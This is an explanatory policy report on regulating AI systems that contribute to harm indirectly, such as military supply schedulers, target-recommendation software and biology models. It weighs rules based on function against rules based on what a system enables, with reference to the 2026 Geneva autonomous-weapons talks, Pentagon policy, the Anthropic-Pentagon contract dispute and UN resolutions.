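# Regulating AI systems that contribute to harm indirectly: targeting support, logistics and biology

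## How an AI system can contribute to harm without causing it directly

Many of the AI systems that armies, companies and laboratories use never harm anyone directly. They forecast how much ammunition a unit will need, rank possible targets, or answer a scientist's question about a protein. Any harm comes from what a person or another machine then does with the result. Governments have long had rules for weapons and dangerous pathogens, but software that is one or more steps removed from either is harder to classify. A regulator could classify it by the task it performs or by what that task allows someone else to do.

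A system's direct function is the task it carries out itself, such as releasing a weapon, ranking a list or answering a question. Some direct functions are also support functions, meaning that their output causes harm only if a person or another system acts on it. Ranking a list of buildings to bomb is a support function because a person or another system must still release the bomb. An enabling technology is any tool, component or body of knowledge that makes a harmful act possible, cheaper or faster without being that act. Electricity and the internal combustion engine are examples, and the military analyst Paul Scharre has compared AI as a whole to both. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) builds on these comparisons and argues that nobody should try to regulate "AI" as such, because an objection to a program that recommends targets may not apply to one that schedules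 aircraft maintenance.

Finally, "dual-use" in European Union export law describes goods and software with both civil and military uses, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary of the regulation. In biology, people also use the term for work that could either help or harm, whether or not a military is involved. All these labels overlap. A route planner can be dual-use, be an enabling technology and perform a support function at once, so knowing that one label applies is not enough to decide how strictly to treat it.

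### A supply scheduler, a target recommender and a biology model

The argument is easier to follow with particular systems in view, and the same ones will recur throughout.

The supply scheduler forecasts what units or clinics will need and proposes what to send them and when. Armies already have such programs. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported on the US Army's Quarterly Resupply Model, a machine-learning program that produced 27,300 forecasts of ammunition requirements in an experiment. Its accuracy was 74%, compared with 25% for the Army's current system. Federal News Network (2026) described prototypes of a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, which the Pentagon hopes will help it plan around shortages before they happen. The US Army's *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* describes other tools that combine threat intelligence, terrain data and weather forecasts to find delivery routes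 that avoid ambushes.

Suppose the scheduler's output is a proposed delivery of artillery shells. At least four human acts must follow before the shells injure anyone: a logistics officer approves the delivery, drivers make it, a commander orders a fire mission, and a gun crew loads and fires. The logistics officer may know nothing about the target. Without the scheduler, the shells would probably still arrive, though perhaps late or in the wrong number.

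The target recommender sifts intelligence data and proposes people or objects to attack. The chain from its output to harm is much shorter. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a program that wrongly presents a harmless person as a threat. Harm follows only if a human both accepts the information as true and acts on it. These conditions are separate because a commander can believe the recommendation and still hold fire if there are families in the building.

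A biology model helps a researcher design a protein, plan an experiment or work out why the last one failed. Engineers of biological systems work in a loop of designing, building, testing and learning, and the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found that AI adds most at the start, where researchers form ideas and produce designs. The National Academies also observed that the risk becomes physical only when someone produces the biological agent. A person with bad intentions must still obtain the DNA or other materials, make the agent, find out whether it works, and release it. Some of that labour is shrinking. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points to autonomous laboratories that run experiments with minimal or no active human participation, so people may come to perform fewer of the steps between design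 and product. Researchers test how much a model helps someone who could not otherwise do the work through uplift studies, which compare people working with and without such a model.

These systems also contribute to harm for different reasons. The biology model is most dangerous when it works well for someone who intends harm. The obvious fear with the target recommender is that it will mark a civilian as a fighter, although a correct recommendation may also lead to a death. The supply scheduler can contribute to harm by keeping guns supplied when it works accurately or by leaving a clinic without vaccine when it fails. A regulator worried about mistakes could therefore want quite different rules for the same program than a regulator worried about misuse.

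### Weapons and decision support in the targeting cycle

Armed forces do not decide on an attack in a single moment. They go through a process that military doctrine calls the targeting cycle, and versions of it differ from country to country. Blanchard and Bruun condensed several published doctrines, among them those of NATO and the US Air Force, into four phases:

1. Commanders set the overall goals and objectives.
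2. Staff identify targets, draw up target lists and choose the most suitable means of attack.
3. Forces carry out the mission: they identify the target person or object and attack it.
4. Staff assess how effective the attack was.

In practice, the phases loop back on one another and sometimes run at the same time. Force occurs in phase 3, but the decision to use it can originate in phase 1, 2 or 3. This matters when determining which software contributed to that decision.

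An autonomous weapon system acts in phase 3. It is a weapon that, once a human has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those steps. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), its sensors pick up heat, shape, movement or other signals, and the system matches them against a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a military vehicle. People therefore decide what kind of target the weapon may attack, but not which specific target it attacks or when. Such a weapon doesn't need AI. Air-defence systems can meet the definition while running on simple rule-based software, and some writers also count landmines. States have a similar draft treaty definition, but their talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 with a plan for more talks. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported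 that they made no firm commitment to rein in the weapons.

A decision support system gives people information they use to make decisions, and it can be used in any phase of the targeting cycle. There is little evidence of its use in phase 1. Blanchard and Bruun think that meaningful AI support for setting high-level goals is still more aspiration than fact, though wargaming software may have an indirect influence. In phase 2, programs reportedly nominate targets by looking for people whose patterns of behaviour resemble those of existing suspects. In phase 3, systems can track targets. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone data to alert operators when a target they have already chosen reaches a given place. In phase 4, software can help estimate the damage.

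Decision-support systems describe, predict or recommend, and a single system may do more than one of these. The supply tools illustrate all three. In *From Reactive to Proactive*, Payne and Tan (2026), both logistics officers at the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, report on experiments there. The software that controls the corps's artillery records the rounds fired, and the corps fed that record into a display of remaining stock. The display describes, and its accuracy depends on the gun crews, who still enter the type and number of rounds by hand. The Quarterly Resupply Model predicts future need. A third program, TyrOS from Rune Technologies, recommends, using the artillery data to generate possible resupply plans.

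Payne and Tan also want to connect the ammunition display to the corps's Target Workbench, an application that manages targets from identification to execution, so that planners could see how many munitions a proposed target would consume. They compare this to an online shopper seeing the price before buying. The link would give logisticians better forecasts. It would also show ammunition data to the people choosing targets, so a supply tool would inform phase 2 of the targeting cycle.

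An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack the civilian unless something stops it, whereas if a decision support system makes the same mistake, a person has the chance to catch it. It is much harder to determine whether people catch such mistakes in practice.

The boundary between the two kinds of system is also less firm than the definitions suggest. The American Patriot air-defence system has two modes that use identical hardware. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and the operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category can depend on its configuration, the rules of engagement and the command arrangements around it, and that any categorical distinction may have to vary with how the system is used.

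### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs attacks whatever technology the attacker uses. Its rules on conducting hostilities rest on three principles. Distinction requires fighters to separate civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected incidental harm to civilians "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", in the wording that Watchlist's *What does international law say about attacks on schools and hospitals* takes from the ICRC's study of customary law. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians and all feasible steps to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to them. These principles are customary, so they bind every party to every armed conflict, including rebel groups and states that have not signed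 the relevant treaty, as the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on the conflict in the Middle East sets out. People hold these duties and cannot pass them to a program, so a commander who relies on a program's recommendation remains legally responsible for the attack.

### Four things a rule can attach to

Humanitarian law covers a commander's duties at the moment of attack in much more detail than the software used in the steps leading up to it. A government that wants to regulate that software can start in several ways.

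A law can regulate an AI system according to its direct function. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions does this by requiring states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. This duty clearly covers autonomous weapons, but Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear how far it covers decision-support systems.

A rule can instead be based on what an AI system enables. The National Academies recommended an "if-then" strategy for biology, under which the government should assess the risk of bioweapons if a model appears that could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate. A capability threshold, meaning a certain level of model ability, triggers the assessment regardless of what the developer built the model for.

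Rules can also be based on the user's purpose and conduct. European export law requires authorisation to export listed dual-use items. Unlisted items also need authorisation if, for example, they are intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo, so an exporter may need authorisation to export the same item to one buyer but not to another.

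A rule can also regulate another step in the chain instead of the AI system. Under a White House policy of 5 November 2026, anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who check both the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service notes that these duties fall on suppliers and customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI models.

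The supply scheduler shows how far apart these approaches can be, because a scheduler for vaccines resembles one for ammunition. In 2020 the US government prepared to distribute COVID-19 vaccine with a data platform called Tiberius. *Technology, expertise help determine vaccine distribution* (Simunaci, 2020) describes the plan. An expert committee would recommend who should receive doses first, and the health secretary would set the priorities. Staff would enter those decisions, Tiberius would compute a quantity for each state or other jurisdiction, and officials there would choose the clinics and hospitals to which distributors would deliver. The procedure for supplying ammunition to gun batteries would be nearly the same. Palantir, the company behind Tiberius, advertised it alongside its Army readiness software in the brochure *Logistics & Supply Chain* (2022), and the XVIII Airborne Corps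 also built its ammunition display with Palantir's tools.

A rule that classifies systems by their direct function would put the two schedulers in the same class. Each takes in stocks, needs and priorities and returns quantities. Neither selects a target or releases a weapon, so a rule written for weapons would not cover either.

A rule about what the system enables is harder to apply, because "enables" can mean two things. If the regulator considers what the program could do in anybody's hands, the two schedulers are again treated alike, but this time the vaccine scheduler shares whatever burden falls on the ammunition scheduler, since an army could load it with different data. If the regulator considers what the program makes possible where it is installed, the two are treated differently, because one supports vaccination and the other supports sustained artillery fire.

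Purpose and conduct also distinguish the two schedulers, but in a different way. A vaccine scheduler could be sold freely to a health ministry, while selling an ammunition scheduler to the army of a country under embargo would need a licence. But the army can use its scheduler to supply a lawful defence, and the ministry can use its own to withhold doses from a region whose people the government dislikes. A rule based on conduct after the sale could therefore restrict the vaccine scheduler and not the ammunition scheduler.

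The effect of regulating a step in the supply chain depends on which step is chosen. A government could require a named official to sign for every shipment before it leaves a depot, but this rule would apply to vaccines as well as shells and would leave the scheduling software unregulated. It could instead place the duty at the order to fire. That would exclude vaccine deliveries, but the duty would fall on a commander who may never have seen the scheduling software.

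## The case for classifying systems by their direct function

Weapons rules based on direct function usually give special treatment to any system that can find and attack a target without a person making those choices. Such rules would not cover a target recommender, a supply scheduler or a biology model, however much harm their users went on to do.

One argument for accepting this large gap is that an inspector can check where a system falls. An engineer can test whether a drone attacks by itself by cutting the operator's link at a test range and watching what it does. Deciding whether a supply program "enables" attacks would require predicting who will buy it, what data they will load and what they would have managed without it. A functional rule treats the ammunition and vaccine schedulers alike, so nobody has to guess about the customer. Manufacturers can also work out whether the rule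 will apply to a system before they build it.

Defenders can also argue that a recommendation always passes through a commander who is already bound by humanitarian law. With an autonomous weapon, no person chooses the particular target, so new rules have more to add. This argument depends on commanders weighing what the software proposes. If they approve everything unread, defenders can reply that they are breaking existing rules, which should be enforced. However, a commander who approves a plausible but wrong recommendation, with no time or means to check it, may not have broken any rule.

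Governments would also find a short list of covered systems easier to accept. Every modern army uses software to plan, count stock and sort intelligence, and few governments would sign a treaty that might cover all of it. The European Union made a similar concession for civilian software in its AI Act, which exempts some systems that only perform preparatory tasks from its strictest duties. The talks in Geneva are the best test of whether a narrow scope wins agreement.

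### What counts as an autonomous weapon in the Geneva text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts specific weapons such as blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) met formally for thirty days under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch. Its task was to agree on the elements of an instrument without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. Delegates worked from a "rolling text", a draft that the Chair revised throughout the talks.

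GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 version) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon with other technology. The combination must be able to perform three tasks, identifying a target, selecting it and engaging it, while no human operator intervenes in them.

Each part of this description excludes some systems. The system must include a weapon, so software alone never qualifies. The weapon and the software must also be functionally integrated. In a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), New Zealand's delegate took this to mean that the parts operate together to make identification, selection and engagement possible. In this sense, a program at headquarters that produces a list for an air base to read is not integrated with the aircraft, but one that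 sends coordinates straight to an armed drone might be integrated with the drone.

To meet the definition, a system must identify, select and engage a target itself, with no person performing any of the three tasks. Identifying a target means recognising, for instance, that a signal comes from a military radar. Selecting it means choosing that radar as the thing to attack, and engaging it means applying force. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, treats the capacity to select a target without human intervention as the core of the definition.

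Only human intervention in these tasks stops a weapon from counting as autonomous. People always build the weapon, launch it and tell it what to look for, so no weapon would be autonomous if those actions counted too. The December text therefore covered a system even if an operator had set the parameters of its targets. It also covered systems used only to injure people or destroy objects, despite the word "lethal".

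The target recommender fails this test because it has no weapon and because a person selects the target and orders the attack. The reported Israeli system that alerts operators when a chosen person reaches a given place operates much closer to the moment of attack, but it also fails, because people chose the target and launch the strike. The scheduler and the biology model are even further from meeting the test.

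One odd result is that the December text's recommendation that states reduce automation bias applied only to autonomous weapons, not to advisory software. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement, and it is a particular danger when a person must judge a machine's advice.

### How paragraph 25 changed

Much of the negotiation concerned single words. The December draft restored "identify" to the list of tasks, added "functionally" before "integrated" and replaced "user" with "operator", according to Acheson (2026), *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. By June 2026, "functionally integrated" described the technological components rather than the whole combination, and the "human operator" had become "a human operating the system", as quoted in Sari (2026), *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons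 Systems*. In July the passage became paragraph 25 of the group's draft final report. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called it a "workable and principled definition" and urged states not to narrow it.

At the last session, from 31 August to 4 September, delegates argued over weapons whose target a person has already picked. With a "fire-and-forget" missile, a type armies have used for decades, a gunner locks onto a tank and the missile then steers itself there. A second sentence in sub-paragraph (a) exempted attacks on targets that people had determined themselves. Ireland's delegate called the sentence a loophole, because the operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer and further the weapon travels. If a weapon sent after a column of army trucks arrives an hour later, buses may be on the road instead. Brazil proposed adding a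 reference to the time and circumstances of the attack, and Ireland, Panama and Nigeria supported it.

The delegates also disagreed over wording. The Chair had suggested an exception for a "specific group of targets". Bangladesh feared that a person could then define the group and let the weapon select the targets within it, so it preferred "group of specific targets", as did the ICRC. South Korea wanted to mention lethal force in the opening lines. Panama objected to any limit to lethal force because humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death.

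Hours before the group adopted its report, the Chair read out how the group should understand the result. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the Chair said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, regardless of the designers' purpose or the system's primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and primary function but had not adopted them. The Chair also addressed Bangladesh's worry while keeping the disputed word order. A "specific group" is one determined by the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the weapon selects which objects to attack, the weapon stays in the category. An order to attack "those six tanks on the bridge" would fall under the exception, unlike an order to attack "any tank in the valley".

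A functional rule can classify a system by its purpose or, as paragraph 25 does, by what it can do. The same convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers goes by purpose and covers laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. A manufacturer can dispute what it designed a weapon for more easily than it can dispute a test result.

Still, the exception fits awkwardly with the rest of the paragraph. The paragraph describes weapons that can choose their own targets, but the exception turns on whether a person chose the target in a particular attack, so the same missile could fall under the description one day and the exception the next. The Chair's explanation is also only a statement for the record. Türkiye said it was ready to join the consensus, but recorded its view that the paragraph is merely descriptive and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding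 instrument.

The group officially adopted the report by consensus on 4 September, although the Chair had stopped the clock and the meeting ended early the next morning. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. It affirms the need for human control and judgement, where the December draft had referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

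Another paragraph, covering manufacturing and other matters, had been removed a day earlier. In the 3 September transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) series, the Chair explained that some delegations would not accept the paragraph's "shall", which implied treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations.

These cuts matter for software because its makers could have had duties during design and development. *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026) found that the framework places few direct obligations on companies that develop autonomous capabilities. The maker of a target recommender, which is not a covered weapon, has no duties under this text.

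### What the narrow scope won

Russia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States all accepted one description of an autonomous weapon after more than a decade of talks, which supports the political argument. Support for turning the elements into law also grew. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details of Elements* (2025) reports that 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members.

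At the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, the parties had to decide what to do next. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported two proposals made before the conference. Seven countries wanted twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, the incoming chair of the relevant committee, proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject.

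The convention decides by consensus, so such majorities could not settle the matter. The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

According to Jurist, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol, while the United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that humanitarian law already governs these weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding protocol or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate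 negotiating mandate. Jurist attributes the lack of a mandate to both the United States and Russia, whereas Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, attributes it to Russia.

The outcome only partly supports the political argument. A narrow scope produced a shared description but no binding rule, and it isn't clear that the scope was the obstacle. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript includes a preparatory meeting in September at which Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for any additional restrictions on weapons that use AI and spoke of the advantages of autonomous ones. A government that holds this view would reject a treaty whether its definition was narrower or wider. Leaving target recommenders out of the text did not win over Russia or the United States, although including them would hardly have helped.

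### The Pentagon's own line

The United States regulates its own forces' weapons by function through Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The version in use in 2026 dates from January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to news reports, the directive does not ban these weapons. Senior officials must review many of them before development begins and again before troops receive them. In an annotated copy of the directive, Scharre (2023) welcomed a new provision that sets up administrative support for these reviews.

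The directive has a wider scope than the Geneva text because it also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find possible targets, track them and point them out to the operator. The directive therefore covers a targeting aid inside a weapon system, although usually without requiring the senior review. It does not cover a separate program that sends the same suggestions to a headquarters, even if the people reading them are just as likely to accept them. In this case, classification by function depends partly on how the manufacturer packages the software.

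Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on how troops use it. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a missile that can recognise and attack enemy tanks is semi-autonomous if the operator identifies one tank and fires at it. The same missile is autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over an area and attack the tanks it finds there.

### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to write a similar line into a Pentagon contract. It won the $200 million contract in July 2025, and the Trump administration accepted its usage restrictions at the time. In January 2026 a Pentagon strategy memorandum required the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop two exclusions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

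The dispute became public in February, when President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March, the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it considered the company a supply-chain risk. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, notes that the government had previously applied the same statute to vendors with links to foreign adversaries, such as Huawei. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. It accepted the broad clause but reportedly obtained safeguards, including a ban on directing fully autonomous weapons.

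Anthropic sued in March, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation unlawful. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge* that Lin found the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its own model. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal. A second case, over a designation under a different statute, was then still before the federal appeals court in Washington.

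The ruling concerned retaliation, so it did not settle where a limit on military AI should lie. The limit the two sides argued over would not have restricted most military uses. Neither of Anthropic's exclusions covers a model that sorts intelligence and proposes targets for people to approve. Rosen observes that armed forces already use AI short of lethal autonomy, to support decisions and generate targets, in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and that neither policy nor law has properly addressed the harm to civilians.

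The dispute also shows why a system's function can be hard to test. A missile comes with a sensor and a warhead, and an engineer can establish what they do together. Claude can summarise a maintenance manual, but it can also help to steer a drone if someone connects it to one. Justice Department lawyers told the court in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would physical hardware. They were defending the designation, but their point also weakens the case for a simple bench test. For a general-purpose model, the inspector has to examine the model, software and weapon together, and the company that trained the model may never see that combination.

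### When the operator changes the mode

The Patriot air-defence system engages targets by itself only in auto-fire mode, so its classification depends on whether the test is what a system can do or what it is doing. On the Chair's reading of paragraph 25, a Patriot battery is always in the category because it is capable of autonomous attack whichever mode it is in. On the Pentagon's approach to the tank-hunting missile, it would enter the category only when the crew switched to auto-fire.

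Classifying systems by capability prevents operators from escaping the rule by switching modes before an inspection. But it also covers air-defence systems that armies already own and intend to keep, which helps to explain why the December text left room for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". The American directive contains such an exclusion. It exempts supervised systems from the senior review when they defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks that leave people too little time to decide. A Patriot battery guarding an airfield would seem to qualify, so changing its mode would change its classification without adding a review.

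A critic can use the Patriot case to argue against classifying systems by their direct function. If an operator's approval takes a system out of the category, an army that dislikes the rules can add an approval button, train its staff to press it quickly and call the result decision support. The classification would then encourage armies to use systems it does not cover. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn et al., 2025) raises a related concern that a decision support system may escape the label "autonomous weapon" because humans oversee it, yet lead to a significant increase in civilian deaths. It also warns that a focus on lethal autonomous weapons may cause people to overlook such systems.

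There is more evidence that people overlook these systems than that the rules drive armies towards them. No Geneva treaty on autonomous weapons exists, so no army can be redesigning its weapons to avoid one. Target-generating software spread in several wars at once, and it lets armies identify more targets faster, whatever the rules on such weapons. The American directive has been in force in some version since 2012 and could in principle have steered developers towards keeping an operator in the process. But it was intended to keep operators in control in most cases, so such a shift would partly be a success. It would be evasion only if the operators' approval had become a formality.

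Defenders of the functional line can answer the objection about the approval button by classifying a system by its mode of use. The test is whether the operator or the system actually identifies, selects and engages the target in that mode. By this test, a Patriot is an autonomous weapon while it is in auto-fire mode. A drone that attacks unless an operator objects within two seconds might also count as autonomous, because the operator has no real part in selecting the target. This would catch many autonomous weapons that are presented as human-controlled.

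But asking whether an operator really selected a target also makes the functional line harder to verify, and ease of verification was part of its appeal. An inspector can read the position of a mode switch from a log. To decide whether the operator really made the selection, the inspector must know how much time the operator had, what was on the screen and how often operators rejected a proposed target. These facts depend on how people work, so they can change from one shift to the next while the hardware and software stay the same.

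Classification by mode of use works only for systems that control a weapon. A regulator can reclassify a Patriot battery or an armed drone when its crew changes the settings. A program that only writes lists of targets has no setting in which it attacks anything, so the rule does not cover it, even if every name on its lists leads to a strike.

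## The case for classifying systems by what they enable

Supporters of classifying systems by what they enable argue that the rules should cover systems that recommend targets, even if those systems never fire a weapon. A family killed in an air strike suffers the same harm whether an officer approved the target or a missile selected it. If regulation exists to prevent such deaths, supporters argue, it should be stricter for systems that contribute more to them.

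If systems are classified by what they enable, a support system can matter more than a weapon. A drone with a faulty sensor may attack the wrong vehicle, but a target recommender with the same fault can mislead every unit that uses its lists. A fleet of drones running one program would also share a fault. In both cases, the danger grows with the number of attacks the system influences, whether or not it carries them out.

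Blanchard and Bruun describe two further effects. First, when staff can approve targets faster, they can launch more attacks in a short period, or attack before anyone has discovered that civilians are present. Second, a program that ranks targets influences which ones a commander looks at, and information the program filtered out is much harder for the commander to question than an entry on the screen.

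On this view, the commander's approval lowers the probability of harm because it is a chance to stop a mistake, and a regulator should give credit for the mistakes it actually stops. But defenders deny that approval eliminates the software's contribution to harm.

### Article 36's call for a halt

In 2026, Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, called on states to stop using AI-driven systems "as a basis for target recommendations in armed conflict" until they have agreed on international rules. Richard Moyes and Albane Guyot explain why in Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*.

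Moyes and Guyot warn that biased datasets could lead to attacks on the wrong people, and that the demand for data encourages surveillance of whole populations. They also object to software that labels people in bulk for the purposes of violence, because it treats them as objects to process. They argue that the law of war depends on moments when a morally engaged person decides, and that both AI targeting and autonomous weapons threaten those moments.

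Some states have argued that AI could help to protect civilians. Moyes and Guyot reply that the pattern so far has been more attacks with "scant human evaluation", and that hypothetical benefits should not outweigh harm that civilians have already suffered.

The proposed rules would prevent AI from serving as the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. States would have to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and any harm that results. People would have a right to keep their personal data out of these systems, and companies would have to protect that right.

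These arguments need different kinds of evidence. The objection to labelling people in bulk would apply even if every recommendation were accurate. The claim about more attacks and less scrutiny is empirical, but the statement includes no figures for either. A government could accept the claim but prefer to require longer reviews instead of a halt.

The reasons for the halt are mostly about consequences, but the halt itself applies to a function. An inspector would ask whether a program generates, identifies or recommends targets. The target recommender does, while the supply scheduler and the biology model do not. Article 36 has in effect moved the functional line one step back from the weapon, and the line is still mostly clear but keeps some of its gaps. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, for instance, wants planners to see how many munitions each proposed target would consume. Software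 that only displayed that number would probably fall outside the halt, but it would probably fall inside if it began to rank targets by how few munitions the corps would need to destroy them.

### Where states could discuss decision support

No international forum deals specifically with decision support systems for targeting. Blanchard and Bruun describe three ways states could address these systems.

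States could add these systems to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Delegates have spent a decade on how people work with machines that help to choose targets, and much of that knowledge would apply here too. But the talks are about weapons, whether or not they use AI, so delegates might miss what regulators have learned from AI in hospitals and policing. Decision support also has far more uses than autonomous weapons do. The group would have to choose the few programs closest to weapons or give each program little time.

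In November 2026, the review conference agreed to two further years of work on autonomous weapons. That makes this route harder, because adding advisory software would reopen a description the experts had only just settled.

Alternatively, states could start a process devoted to decision support. This could cover subjects that the weapons talks have neglected, such as mass data collection and human rights law. It would also take time and expertise, and states would first have to agree on which systems to discuss. Blanchard and Bruun warn that two processes could produce contradictory rules where the systems overlap. For example, one set of rules might apply to a Patriot battery in manual mode and another in auto-fire mode.

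Finally, states could discuss military AI as a whole and expect the results to cover decision support too. This is the most flexible option, but it would probably produce general principles without detailed measures against the specific risks of advisory software.

Blanchard and Bruun found that the similarities and differences between the two kinds of system could justify any of these choices, and that the decision would depend on political will. They did recommend that states consider whether they need a dedicated process.

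### How far states have gone beyond weapons

States have mostly discussed military AI in general. The United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, 79/239, on 24 December 2024. In the text, reproduced in *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), members affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI capabilities "as well as the systems they enable". That wording covers target recommenders and supply schedulers as well as drones, but it does not adopt the test that supporters of this view want, which would rank systems by the harm they make possible.

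The resolution began a slow process of consultation. It asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report, and resolution 80/58 of December 2025 then provided for three days of informal exchanges on that report (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026, *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism*). For the second resolution, 167 states voted in favour and five abstained (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution but had changed sides by the time of the vote described in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025).

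At the same meeting, the Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. These are support systems that carry warnings and orders and are separate from the warheads. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states (France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) were among the nine opposed. States can therefore write a demand about support software, but agreement does not become easier simply because the possible harm is greater.

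The Netherlands began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) outside the United Nations. The third was held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported that only 35 of the 80 states represented signed its recommendations, and that the United States and China did not. The signatories called for closer risk assessment and for records of decisions that would let investigators establish who was responsible, but the recommendations are not binding. Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer at the Dutch defence ministry, told the summit that the rule requiring a human to trigger every weapon was already out of date. Van der Vlugt wanted regulations to define responsibility across the whole chain of command and the life cycle of a system. Such regulations would cover software used well before an attack.

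The exchanges under resolution 80/58 followed in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) reports that proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information sharing and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. The United States stayed away and Russia opposed any binding measure. Marta Bo, who attended for the Asser Institute (2026), a Dutch centre for international law, welcomed the growing attention to decision support as broadening the debate.

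Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reported that most participating states wanted a new United Nations process open to every country. Many favoured a working group, which could focus on particular topics, such as designing responsible systems. China supported a new process. Russia accepted the idea of a dialogue if it worked by consensus, which would let any state block the result. The United States had argued that deciding the future of AI at the United Nations violates national sovereignty.

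On 30 October 2026, the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a third resolution on military AI with 171 votes in favour. Nguyen (2026) reported in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. If states chose to focus on decision support, this dialogue could become the dedicated process that Blanchard and Bruun described, but its subject is military AI in general.

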